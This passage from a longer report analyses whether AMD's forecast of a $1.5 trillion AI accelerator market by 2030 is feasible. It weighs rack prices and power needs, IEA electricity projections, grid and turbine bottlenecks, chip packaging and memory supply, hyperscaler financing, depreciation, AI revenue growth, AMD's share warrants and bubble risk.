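The power figure is fairly reliable because it comes from the companies that designed the layout, but it is a maximum (Fierce Network, *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint*, 2026). Racks will usually draw less, though builders have to supply enough power for the peak. The layout's largest cluster uses 10.4 megawatts (MW) for its 42 racks. Buyers would need to install 6,500 to 7,100 such clusters in one year.

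The price of a Helios rack is much less certain. Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million* gives the same range but attributes it to an industry estimate, so it is probably the same estimate reported twice. Around the October 2025 summit, TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree* put Helios at only $3 million. Estimates for Nvidia's competing Rubin rack also vary, from $3 million to $7 million in a DigiTimes report cited by Wccftech.

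The table shows how the result changes with the price, at 246 kW per rack. The last column adds 20% for cooling and other losses, the allowance that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses for hyperscalers. Epoch AI adds 40% for other owners.

| Price per rack | Racks for $1.5 trillion | Power for the racks | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 500,000 | 123 GW | 148 GW |
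| $4 million | 375,000 | 92 GW | 111 GW |
| $5 million | 300,000 | 74 GW | 89 GW |
| $5.5 million | 273,000 | 67 GW | 81 GW |
| $7 million | 214,000 | 53 GW | 63 GW |

Dividing $1.5 trillion by the price of a rack probably gives too few racks, even if the price is right, because it includes equipment that AMD's accelerator forecast appears to leave out. If accelerators make up 80% of the price, $1.5 trillion of them would fill 25% more racks and draw 84 to 92 GW.

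Past sales also suggest a higher figure. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of power, including cooling and other equipment. Buyers had spent roughly $350 billion on those chips, if AMD's market figures for 2023 and 2025 are right and the 2024 figure fell between them. At that rate, about $12 billion per gigawatt, $1.5 trillion of chips would need about 125 GW.

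But buyers are paying more per kilowatt of equipment as chips become more capable and memory becomes more expensive. If that price rises 10% a year from 2026 to 2030, the original estimate of 67 to 74 GW falls to between 46 and 50 GW.

### Much more power than the IEA expects

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects far less growth than AMD's forecast implies. In April 2026, the IEA projected in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. By November, its projection had risen to about 1,000 TWh, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). A constant load of one gigawatt (GW) uses 8.76 TWh a year, so the increase from 485 to 1,000 TWh equals a constant load of about 59 GW. That increase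 is spread over five years and includes data centers that do no AI work.

AI data centers account for only part of these totals. The IEA expects their electricity use to triple by 2030. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides by IEA analyst Kauf (2026), shows other data centers' use growing by 40%. Together with the April totals, those growth rates imply that AI data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030.

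AMD's forecast would require much more electricity than the IEA's figures leave room for. Suppose the market grows steadily to $1.5 trillion, buyers pay Helios prices throughout, and the racks run at 60% of their maximum power on average. If the racks bought in 2030 run for half that year, equipment bought from 2026 onward would use about 940 TWh in 2030, including cooling. The IEA's figures leave room for about 340 TWh, or 510 TWh if owners retire every older AI chip. To fit within 340 TWh, the racks would have to run at 22% of their maximum power on average, or a rack with the same power use would have to cost about $14.5 million.

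The IEA's projection is probably too low, though. Electricity use by AI data centers grew by about 56 TWh, or 50%, in 2025. The projection implies average growth of only 68 TWh a year through 2030, although accelerator sales in 2026 are likely to be at least 50% higher than in 2025. The projection also isn't a limit on what utilities could supply. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) noted that the November figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, one of several it publishes.

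Still, the IEA knows about the boom and has kept its projection low because of shortages. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, noted that the IEA's only significant revision in April was to lower its fastest-growth case for the next few years because of physical limits on construction. AMD's path requires nearly three times the increase the IEA projects, so a gap would remain even if the IEA's projection were much too low.

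Current construction is also far below what the 2030 forecast would require. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports just over 23 GW of data center capacity under construction worldwide, measured by the power available to computing equipment. If builders finished all of it in one year and used it only for AI, it would hold about a third of the racks forecast for 2030.

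Owners could also replace old chips with new racks. The 30 GW needed to run all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could power about $530 billion of Helios racks. That would help considerably, but owners can make this swap only once, and buyers on the steady path spend $3.9 trillion by 2030. Many older buildings would also need new cooling, because a Helios rack can draw about 20 times as much power as a conventional one.

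### Waiting for a grid connection

Before a data center can draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid, its developer must ask the utility for a connection, and engineers study whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load when demand is highest. If they can't, the developer waits for new transformers and sometimes a new power line. Transformer delivery takes two to three years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

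More than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind farms, solar plants and batteries that would add to the supply, so it isn't a measure of data center demand alone. The agency thinks better equipment and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of the projects fairly soon. Under a flexible connection, a data center gets power earlier if it agrees to use less when the grid is short, which it could do by running on batteries or postponing some training.

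In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid problems could delay about 20% of the data center capacity planned by 2030. Delays of that size would leave the 2030 market only slightly below AMD's forecast. Suppose buyers order accelerators only when a site is ready, so a fifth of each year's purchases slip to the next year. On the steady path, $300 billion of purchases would move out of 2030 and $200 billion would move in from 2029, for a total of $1.4 trillion. Longer delays, or projects that developers never start, would reduce the total much more.

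### Gas turbines at the data center

Some American developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from natural gas. Kauf's slides show 47 GW of such projects proposed or in development in the United States. *The IEA Weighs in* put all proposed on-site generation at 70 GW, with only 5.6 GW under construction.

Turbines are the main difficulty. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the wait is now about five years. A turbine ordered in December 2026 would arrive around the end of 2031, too late for a data center that opens in 2030. Data centers didn't directly cause the increase in orders, so developers have to compete with utilities and other buyers for turbines.

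On-site plants also need more capacity than the data centers they serve, because turbines need repairs and an AI data center's computing load can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second. The IEA calculated that developers must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, or 130 to 170 MW for a 100 MW data center. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030. With that much overbuilding, those plants could serve only 9 to 21 GW of data centers, mostly in the United States.

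Most of the power will therefore have to come through the grid. Kitson reported that gas is likely to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centers in 2030, so a turbine shortage would affect grid customers too. Technology companies have signed agreements for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but few of the reactors are likely to be running by 2030.

### Local opposition

A project with money, chips and a grid connection can still fail if local residents oppose it. Voters in 10 American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reported that the industry's only win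 was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents there and elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Data centers have also met opposition in Malaysia, where Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* described protests over water in Johor, a large data center hub.

Developers usually reply that data centers bring tax revenue and construction work and can pay for the power equipment they need. On electricity prices, the IEA's analysis supports developers in some places and their critics in others. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, which works out to $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 TWh and the existing grid can deliver it, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to $83. If the utility has to spend an extra $300 million a year on new lines and power plants, it rises to $108.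 The effect on other customers then depends on whether the data center pays the $300 million.

The votes are a warning, but 41 local measures can't stop construction nationally. A developer who loses in one town can try another, though moving may require a new permit application and a new place in the connection queue. Developers also prefer to stay fairly close to cities. Kauf's slides show that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. So far, opposition seems to delay projects and raise their costs more than it limits how much is built worldwide.

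### Wafers and packaging

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips for AMD, Nvidia and many others, printing them on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its newest processes are 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer. AMD uses the 2-nanometer process for its Venice CPUs, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026).

TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometer chips, 2-nanometer chips and CoWoS packaging was short late in the third quarter of 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Nvidia and Apple had the largest shares, and Amazon's chip unit had recently gained more 3-nanometer capacity. Accelerators therefore compete for wafers with phone chips as well as with each other. TSMC has begun an expansion that Shilov (2026) called unprecedented in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, with several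 factories starting 2-nanometer production.

The finished chips then need packaging. TSMC's main process for accelerators, CoWoS, places processors and memory side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

TSMC plans to double its CoWoS packaging capacity, from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) is consistent with that plan. The packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, far less time than a gas turbine. Customers can also use Intel or Amkor, a packaging specialist.

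TSMC's planned packaging capacity nearly keeps pace with AMD's forecast. On the steady path, accelerator sales grow 2.2-fold from 2026 to 2028, while packaging capacity doubles. A 12% rise in revenue per packaged wafer would make up the difference. The physical quantities also look manageable. The racks in the 2030 forecast contain about 20 million to 22 million GPUs, and 260,000 wafers a month would be enough if each wafer provided the base for about seven GPUs. Each GPU would then have roughly 100 square centimeters, well above what current designs need. However, future accelerators will probably be larger, and some of the capacity will go to other products. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors for AI agents to raise AMD's use of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, in 2027.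 If these processors include CPUs, the growth AMD expects in CPU sales would take packaging capacity from accelerators.

### High-bandwidth memory

The supply of high-bandwidth memory is harder to expand. Each Helios rack holds about 31,000 gigabytes of it, so the racks in the forecast would need 8.5 billion to 9.3 billion gigabytes in 2030. That equals the memory in about 550 million 16-gigabyte laptops, roughly twice the number of PCs sold in a year.

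Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the memory used in AI accelerators. The IEA reported in April 2026 that a shortage had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in* reported that buyers of high-end memory wait one to two years, and predicted that manufacturers would expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Manufacturers have reason to be cautious, because a memory factory takes years to build and pay off, and its owner would suffer if AI demand fell soon after it opened.

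Manufacturers can also shift production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which leaves less for other buyers. AMD said in November that higher memory and component prices had held back PC sales, and it expected PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, according to Eastmoney. Accelerator makers can usually outbid PC makers because the price of memory matters less to a customer who needs a $5 million rack immediately. Shifting production helps AI supply in the short run, but manufacturers can divert only the production they already have.

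### Why scarcity can increase sales in dollars

AMD's forecast is in dollars, so a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily make it wrong. If buyers wanted 25 million accelerators at $60,000 each, they would spend $1.5 trillion. If manufacturers could make only 20 million and buyers bid the price up to $75,000, they would still spend $1.5 trillion, but they would get 20% fewer chips and need 20% less power to run them.

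Something similar seems to be happening already. The price estimate for Helios rose by at least two-thirds between the 2025 summit and the summer of 2026, although the early figure may have been a bad guess. Morgan found that prices were also rising for optical parts and flash storage. TSMC was considering raising its packaging prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

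High prices also have limits, because they make some uses of AI no longer worthwhile and give suppliers a reason to expand. If manufacturers later produce all 25 million accelerators and the price falls to $50,000, the market shrinks to $1.25 trillion even though buyers get more chips.

A shortage of electricity reduces demand for accelerators instead of raising their price, because a company has little reason to buy chips it can't power. It does encourage companies to replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt, and they may pay extra for that efficiency. But the replacements would go into existing data center space, while most of AMD's forecast growth requires new space.

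### Which limit comes first

The next table converts the steady spending path into power for new racks, at $5.25 million each, and compares it with TSMC's packaging plans.

| Year | Power for that year's new racks | TSMC packaging capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14 GW | 130,000 at the end of the year |
| 2027 | 21 GW | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 31 GW | 260,000 |
| 2029 | 47 GW | no reported plan |
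| 2030 | 70 GW | no reported plan |

High-bandwidth memory will probably limit supply first, and it should remain the tightest constraint through 2027. Packaging capacity is also short, but TSMC is expanding it quickly and customers have some alternatives. The 23 GW of data centers under construction could hold the new racks for one of these two years but not both, so electricity is already a problem for some buyers. AMD told investors in November that power, buildings and money were limiting how fast its largest customers could expand, according to Eastmoney.

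Electricity is likely to become the tighter limit from about 2028. More memory and packaging capacity should be available by then, while the power needed for each year's new racks would be rising by about half every year. Developers would have to order many of the turbines and transformers several years before 2030, which leaves them less time to respond.

If builders could power 40 GW of new racks in 2030, those racks would cost about $850 billion at the estimated Helios price. That much power is nearly twice the capacity Arnold counted as under construction. To reach $1.5 trillion without more power, buyers would have to pay about 75% more per kilowatt or spend more than $600 billion on additional racks to replace older chips.

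## Whether the buyers can pay

The largest buyers can probably pay for the growth AMD expects through 2028, but the growth it expects in 2029 and 2030 is much harder to finance. By 2030, spending on AI data centers would far exceed the cash that the hyperscalers' businesses bring in, and AI revenue would have to nearly double every year to cover the cost.

### Who would spend the money

Hyperscalers buy most accelerators today. On the steady path, the accelerator market reaches about $300 billion in 2026. If accelerators make up 40% of data center spending, as in the earlier example, total data center spending would be about $750 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion. Their share of the accelerator market is probably lower than those totals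 suggest, because some of that money pays for warehouses and ordinary servers, and accelerator sales will probably exceed $300 billion. Three-quarters is a reasonable guess.

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic create much of the demand, but they mostly rent their computing from hyperscalers or from specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy GPUs. Even when a developer or a hyperscaler orders chips directly, somebody else may pay for them. Meta's agreement with AMD, for example, allows authorized third parties to buy chips on Meta's behalf.

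Governments and other companies buy the rest. Governments are unlikely to make up for a large shortfall in spending by other buyers, because their finances are getting worse. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that public debt keeps rising relative to GDP and that government borrowing costs are near two-decade highs in several countries. Banks, drug makers and other large companies could spend more, though many prefer to rent accelerators.

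### Capital expenditure and cash

The four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Since January, three of them have raised their forecasts for the year, and Microsoft's forecast is above Fitzgerald's January estimate for the company.

| Company | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
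| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |

Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity. None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027, though Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, 37% more than in 2026. The steady path requires accelerator sales to grow 50% in 2027, but only about 24% if sales reach $360 billion in 2026.

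The companies have less and less cash left after these purchases. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the year to September, down from $209 billion a year before. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

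Fitzgerald's figures also imply operating cash flow of roughly $700 billion over those 12 months. That is free cash flow plus capital expenditure, which was about $640 billion if spending in the last quarter of 2025 fell between the amounts for the quarters on either side. The total is probably a little high, because some of the equipment is leased and the companies haven't yet paid for it.

*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) cites a projection that hyperscalers' earnings will grow 30% a year from 2026 through 2029. Brill runs investment-grade credit for North America at Invesco, an asset manager that may hold these companies' debt. The table applies that growth rate to operating cash flow, extends it to 2030, and compares the result with the total data center spending implied by AMD's forecast, assuming 40 cents of each dollar goes to accelerators. Amounts are in billions of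 dollars.

| Year | Accelerators, steady path | All data center spending | Four hyperscalers' operating cash flow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 299 | 748 | 700 | 48 |
| 2027 | 448 | 1,120 | 910 | 210 |
| 2028 | 670 | 1,675 | 1,183 | 492 |
| 2029 | 1,003 | 2,508 | 1,538 | 970 |
| 2030 | 1,500 | 3,750 | 1,999 | 1,751 |

The four hyperscalers won't have to cover the whole difference. If other buyers pay for a quarter of the spending, the four have enough cash in 2027 and fall only about $70 billion short in 2028. The shortfall grows to about $340 billion in 2029 and $810 billion in 2030. Dividends, share buybacks and Amazon's spending on warehouses would increase these shortfalls.

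华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026) reports in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* that Bloomberg's analysts expect a group of hyperscalers and specialist clouds to spend nearly $4.5 trillion on AI infrastructure over the next three years. If 40 cents of each dollar went to accelerators, the group would buy $1.8 trillion of them, or 85% of what the steady path requires from 2027 to 2029. Chinese companies, governments and other buyers outside the group could plausibly buy the rest.

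### Borrowing

Until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers out of cash flow, but this year they have become some of the world's largest borrowers. Brill lists bond sales of about $99 billion by Amazon, $80 billion by Alphabet, and $25 billion each by Meta and Oracle. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. That implies a total of about $3.8 trillion, so borrowing $810 billion in 2030 would take about a fifth of a bond market of today's size.

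Lenders are still willing to lend, but they want more in return. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, counted $50 billion and another €15 billion raised by four companies between 29 October and 5 November. But Wallstreetcn reported that some American data center developers were paying as much as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds, and that investors had sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily in October over its growing debt. The cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle also rose sharply. Brill says lenders now prefer completed projects to ones under construction, and want faster repayment and more collateral.

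Brill finds the hyperscalers' debts less worrying than they seem from the headlines. Their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) has grown by $323 billion. EBITDA is a weak test of spending on chips, though, because it leaves out the cost of equipment wearing out. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of accelerators that bring in $30 billion a year after power and staff. Its EBITDA rises by $30 billion whether the chips last three years or five. The company makes a good return if they last five years and bring in $150 billion, but it loses money if they last three and bring in only $90 billion.

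Bonds are also only part of what the companies owe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that seven companies have $3 trillion of AI commitments that don't count as debt. The Fed, the US central bank, found more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Meta, for example, is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors are supplying the other $33 billion or so.

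The $3 trillion is less alarming than it sounds. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the figure from company filings and found that most of it was the seven companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. The total is also a maximum, added up over many years without discounting later payments. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, covering equipment, inventory and energy. These commitments look much like debt to a lender, but some of them are orders placed with chip makers, so they count in favor of AMD's forecast, at least for the next few years.

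### What the chips would cost each year

A buyer can recover the price of an accelerator only while the chip is still worth running. Accountants therefore spread the price over the chip's expected life, a practice called depreciation. In the simplest method, straight-line depreciation, a $50,000 accelerator with a five-year life costs its owner $10,000 a year.

The next table applies this method to the whole market on the steady path, counting a full year of depreciation in the year of purchase.

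| Useful life | Purchases still being written off in 2030 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $4,120 billion, from 2025 on | about $690 billion |
| 5 years | $3,920 billion, from 2026 on | about $780 billion |
| 4 years | $3,621 billion, from 2027 on | about $905 billion |
| 3 years | $3,173 billion, from 2028 on | about $1,060 billion |

Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have a useful life of six years, which would give the lowest cost in the table. But accelerators can lose their value before they stop working, because newer chips keep lowering the cost of each token.

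Suppose an accelerator costs $50,000, rents for $25,000 in its first year and needs $4,000 a year for power and upkeep. If competition from newer chips cuts the rent by 40% each year, it falls to $5,400 in the fourth year and $3,240 in the fifth. The fifth year's rent wouldn't cover running costs, so the chip is worth running for only four years. An owner who had planned on six would still have a third of the price, about $16,700, on the books. Worse, the chip would have earned only about $38,400 after running costs, which is less than its purchase price. Rents aren't falling this fast while computing is scarce, so today's chips may well last six years. The risk of such a loss is greater for chips bought in 2029 and 2030, after several years of heavy building.

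Accelerators are less than half of the bill. In the earlier example, the network, CPUs, memory and other equipment cost three-quarters as much as the accelerators, and so do the land, building and power equipment. Alphabet's spending has roughly the same proportions, with about 65% going to servers and networking, compared with 70% in the example. If the other equipment also lasts five years and the buildings and power equipment last 20, the cost in 2030 looks like this:

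| Cost | Amount in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | $784 billion |
| Other computing equipment | $588 billion |
| Land, buildings and power equipment | $147 billion |
| Electricity, 940 TWh at $80 per megawatt-hour | $75 billion |
| Total | about $1.6 trillion |

Electricity is only about 5% of the total, even though its supply may limit the market. Staff, interest, research and any profit for the owners would add to that total.

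Depreciation in 2030 also understates the yearly cost of keeping accelerator spending at that year's level. Buyers would spend $1.5 trillion on accelerators in 2030 but record only $784 billion in depreciation, because they bought far fewer in earlier years. If they kept spending $1.5 trillion a year, depreciation would reach $1.5 trillion by 2034, so AI revenue would have to keep rising for four years after 2030 just to cover the chips.

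### Revenue so far, and the growth it needs

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is $68 billion annualized. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Together the two companies bring in about $118 billion a year.

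The hyperscalers' cloud businesses are growing quickly too. Chittum reported that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud revenue can grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. But adding these sales to the AI developers' revenue would count some money twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $60 for computing, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, but the law firm spent only $100.

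Hyperscalers can also earn back their spending through their own products, for instance by using AI to make advertisements more effective. The latest results offer limited support for this. Google's quarterly search revenue rose 12% to $63.4 billion, after growing 19% in the first quarter. Even if AI caused all of the latest increase, that is about $27 billion a year in extra revenue, and some investors fear that AI answers are replacing ordinary searches. Meta says its Muse AI is still very expensive to run, though it expects Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

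Nobody publishes a total for these gains and the revenue of smaller AI companies, so the table uses two starting points. The first is $118 billion, for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. The second is $236 billion, which assumes everything else adds another $118 billion. For each, the table shows the yearly growth needed to reach several revenue totals in four years.

| What revenue has to cover in 2030 | Amount | Growth a year from $118 billion | Growth a year from $236 billion |
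|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only, five-year life | $784 billion | 61% | 35% |
| Accelerators only, three-year life | $1,058 billion | 73% | 46% |
| Whole data centers, five-year life | $1.6 trillion | 92% | 61% |
| Whole data centers, plus staff, research and profit | $2 trillion | 103% | 71% |

The last row assumes that staff, research and profit add a quarter to the cost.

AI developers have grown faster than any of these rates. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. Its growth then slowed to 47% quarter over quarter, a pace that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, although its annualized revenue barely changed in October and November.

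Four years is a long time to keep this up, however. To reach $1.6 trillion a year, a billion users would have to bring in an average of $1,600 each, either through what they and their employers pay or through extra sales for the companies that serve them. That is plausible for programmers and other professionals if agents do a large part of their work, but it is far too much for people who now use a free chatbot.

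Both developers also lose money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at its present rate. Spread evenly over eight years, that would be $112 billion a year. The hyperscalers that supply Anthropic are counting on that money when they order chips, so if its growth stalled, they would have to find other customers or buy fewer chips.

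### How AMD helps pay for its own sales

AMD has given two large customers the right to buy its shares for almost nothing. Meta received a warrant for 160 million shares at one cent each, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). OpenAI has a warrant of the same size. *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) puts the value of each warrant at about $72.6 billion, based on the closing price of $453.46 on 23 November. Filings Digest (2026), a newsletter about company filings, found nothing else like these warrants in its sample of 4,669 entries.

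The money can go around in a circle as follows:

1. The customer orders AMD GPUs and pays for them with money from its own customers, lenders or investors.
2. AMD ships the GPUs and its revenue rises. Investors may then bid up its share price.
3. After the first gigawatt has shipped, and if AMD's share price is high enough, the first part of the warrant vests, which means the customer has earned the right to those shares.
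4. The customer meets some remaining technical and commercial conditions, pays one cent per share, and can sell the shares at the market price.
5. The customer can spend the proceeds on more AMD GPUs, which count toward the next part of the warrant.

Each warrant's 160 million shares vest in full only if the customer buys six gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price, each warrant would be worth $96 billion. Six gigawatts would cost about $128 billion at the estimated price of a Helios rack, so the shares could return three-quarters of what the customer paid. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost, because the new shares from both warrants together would make up about 16% of the enlarged company.

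AMD's deal with Anthropic works differently. In July, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which is set to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic*, 2026). Weeks later, AMD borrowed $4.75 billion in its largest bond sale ever (Stanciuc, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*, 2026). Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing then named AMD as a buyer of about $2.5 billion of shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase*, 2026). AMD may not have borrowed to fund this investment, but the effect is similar, because AMD takes in money from lenders and puts money into Anthropic, which can use it to buy AMD's chips.

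Critics object that sales supported in this way are weak evidence of what customers would buy with their own money. Fierce Network pointed to circular financing, including the Anthropic stake, as a reason for caution about AMD's market forecasts. The Bank of England makes a broader criticism, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warning that trouble in one place is now more likely to spread. For example, if AMD's share price fell far enough, parts of the warrants wouldn't vest, and OpenAI would lose a source of money just when lenders and other investors were probably becoming more cautious too.

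AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta work more like a large volume discount than a loan, because the customer has to buy GPUs before it can get the shares. Meta's commitment to buy its first gigawatt is binding. AMD said neither warrant was likely to become exercisable before mid-January 2027, so both companies have had to find the money for their first purchases elsewhere. Meta also has a profitable advertising business and could buy GPUs without AMD's help.

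That reply doesn't apply to the Anthropic stake, because AMD can invest before Anthropic buys the chips. But AMD's $5 billion would pay for only about 12% of two gigawatts of Helios racks, which would cost about $43 billion.

Supporters of these deals also say that customers would buy the chips anyway, because they are in short supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply," and Morgan gave the same explanation in July for rising component prices. This argument is stronger for the market as a whole than for AMD, which wouldn't have offered shares worth tens of billions of dollars if it had expected to win these orders on price and performance alone.

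AMD's arrangements can account for little of a $1.5 trillion market. At November's share price, both warrants and the Anthropic stake are together worth about $150 billion, less than 4% of accelerator purchases from 2026 to 2030 on the steady path. Nvidia's support for its customers could matter more. Cape Fear Advisors found that Nvidia's largest guarantee covers up to $105 billion at a data center campus in Ohio. But most of the money for accelerators comes from the hyperscalers' older businesses.

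### Is it a bubble?

An investment bubble is a boom in which companies build far more than their customers will pay for. Central banks have made some of the most detailed arguments that AI could be a bubble, though they haven't said it is one. The Fed attributed high share prices partly to enthusiasm for "super intelligence," according to 财联社's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). It also warned that investment could soon grow faster than it did in the telecom boom of the 1990s, and that companies could lose more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. It estimated that AI-related debt issuance had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

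Telecom companies in that boom laid far more fiber-optic cable than they could use, and many went bankrupt. An AI bust could be worse in one respect, because idle accelerators quickly become obsolete, whereas unused cable is still useful if demand catches up years later. The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data center developers and others involved in AI finance, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

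Jassy has made the most confident case that the buyers can pay. He told analysts in October that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, that Amazon's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years, and that "we can fund this plan." Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, also thinks the hyperscalers are in good shape. According to Wallstreetcn, he told Bloomberg that demand for computing remained very strong and that he expected AI investment to continue through 2027. Unlike many telecom companies in the 1990s, the hyperscalers have large profits from other products, and customers are already using the capacity they build.

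The optimists have better evidence for the next two years, because cloud revenue is growing quickly and computing is still scarce. But Jassy has an interest in reassuring Amazon's shareholders, and Sun's prediction stops three years before 2030. Shareholders are also becoming less patient. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October, their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

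Even without a crash or a default, AMD's forecast could fail because hyperscalers decide to buy fewer chips. Brill expects their capital expenditure to grow more slowly, and thinks their free cash flow will fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029. For that to happen with the cash flow assumed above, the four companies could spend at most about $1.5 trillion on everything in 2029. The steady path requires $2.5 trillion of data center spending that year, so other buyers would have to supply about 40% of it, up from perhaps a quarter today. If they don't, the slowdown that Brill finds reassuring for lenders would leave accelerator sales well short of AMD's forecast.

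## AMD's orders, Helios deliveries and market share

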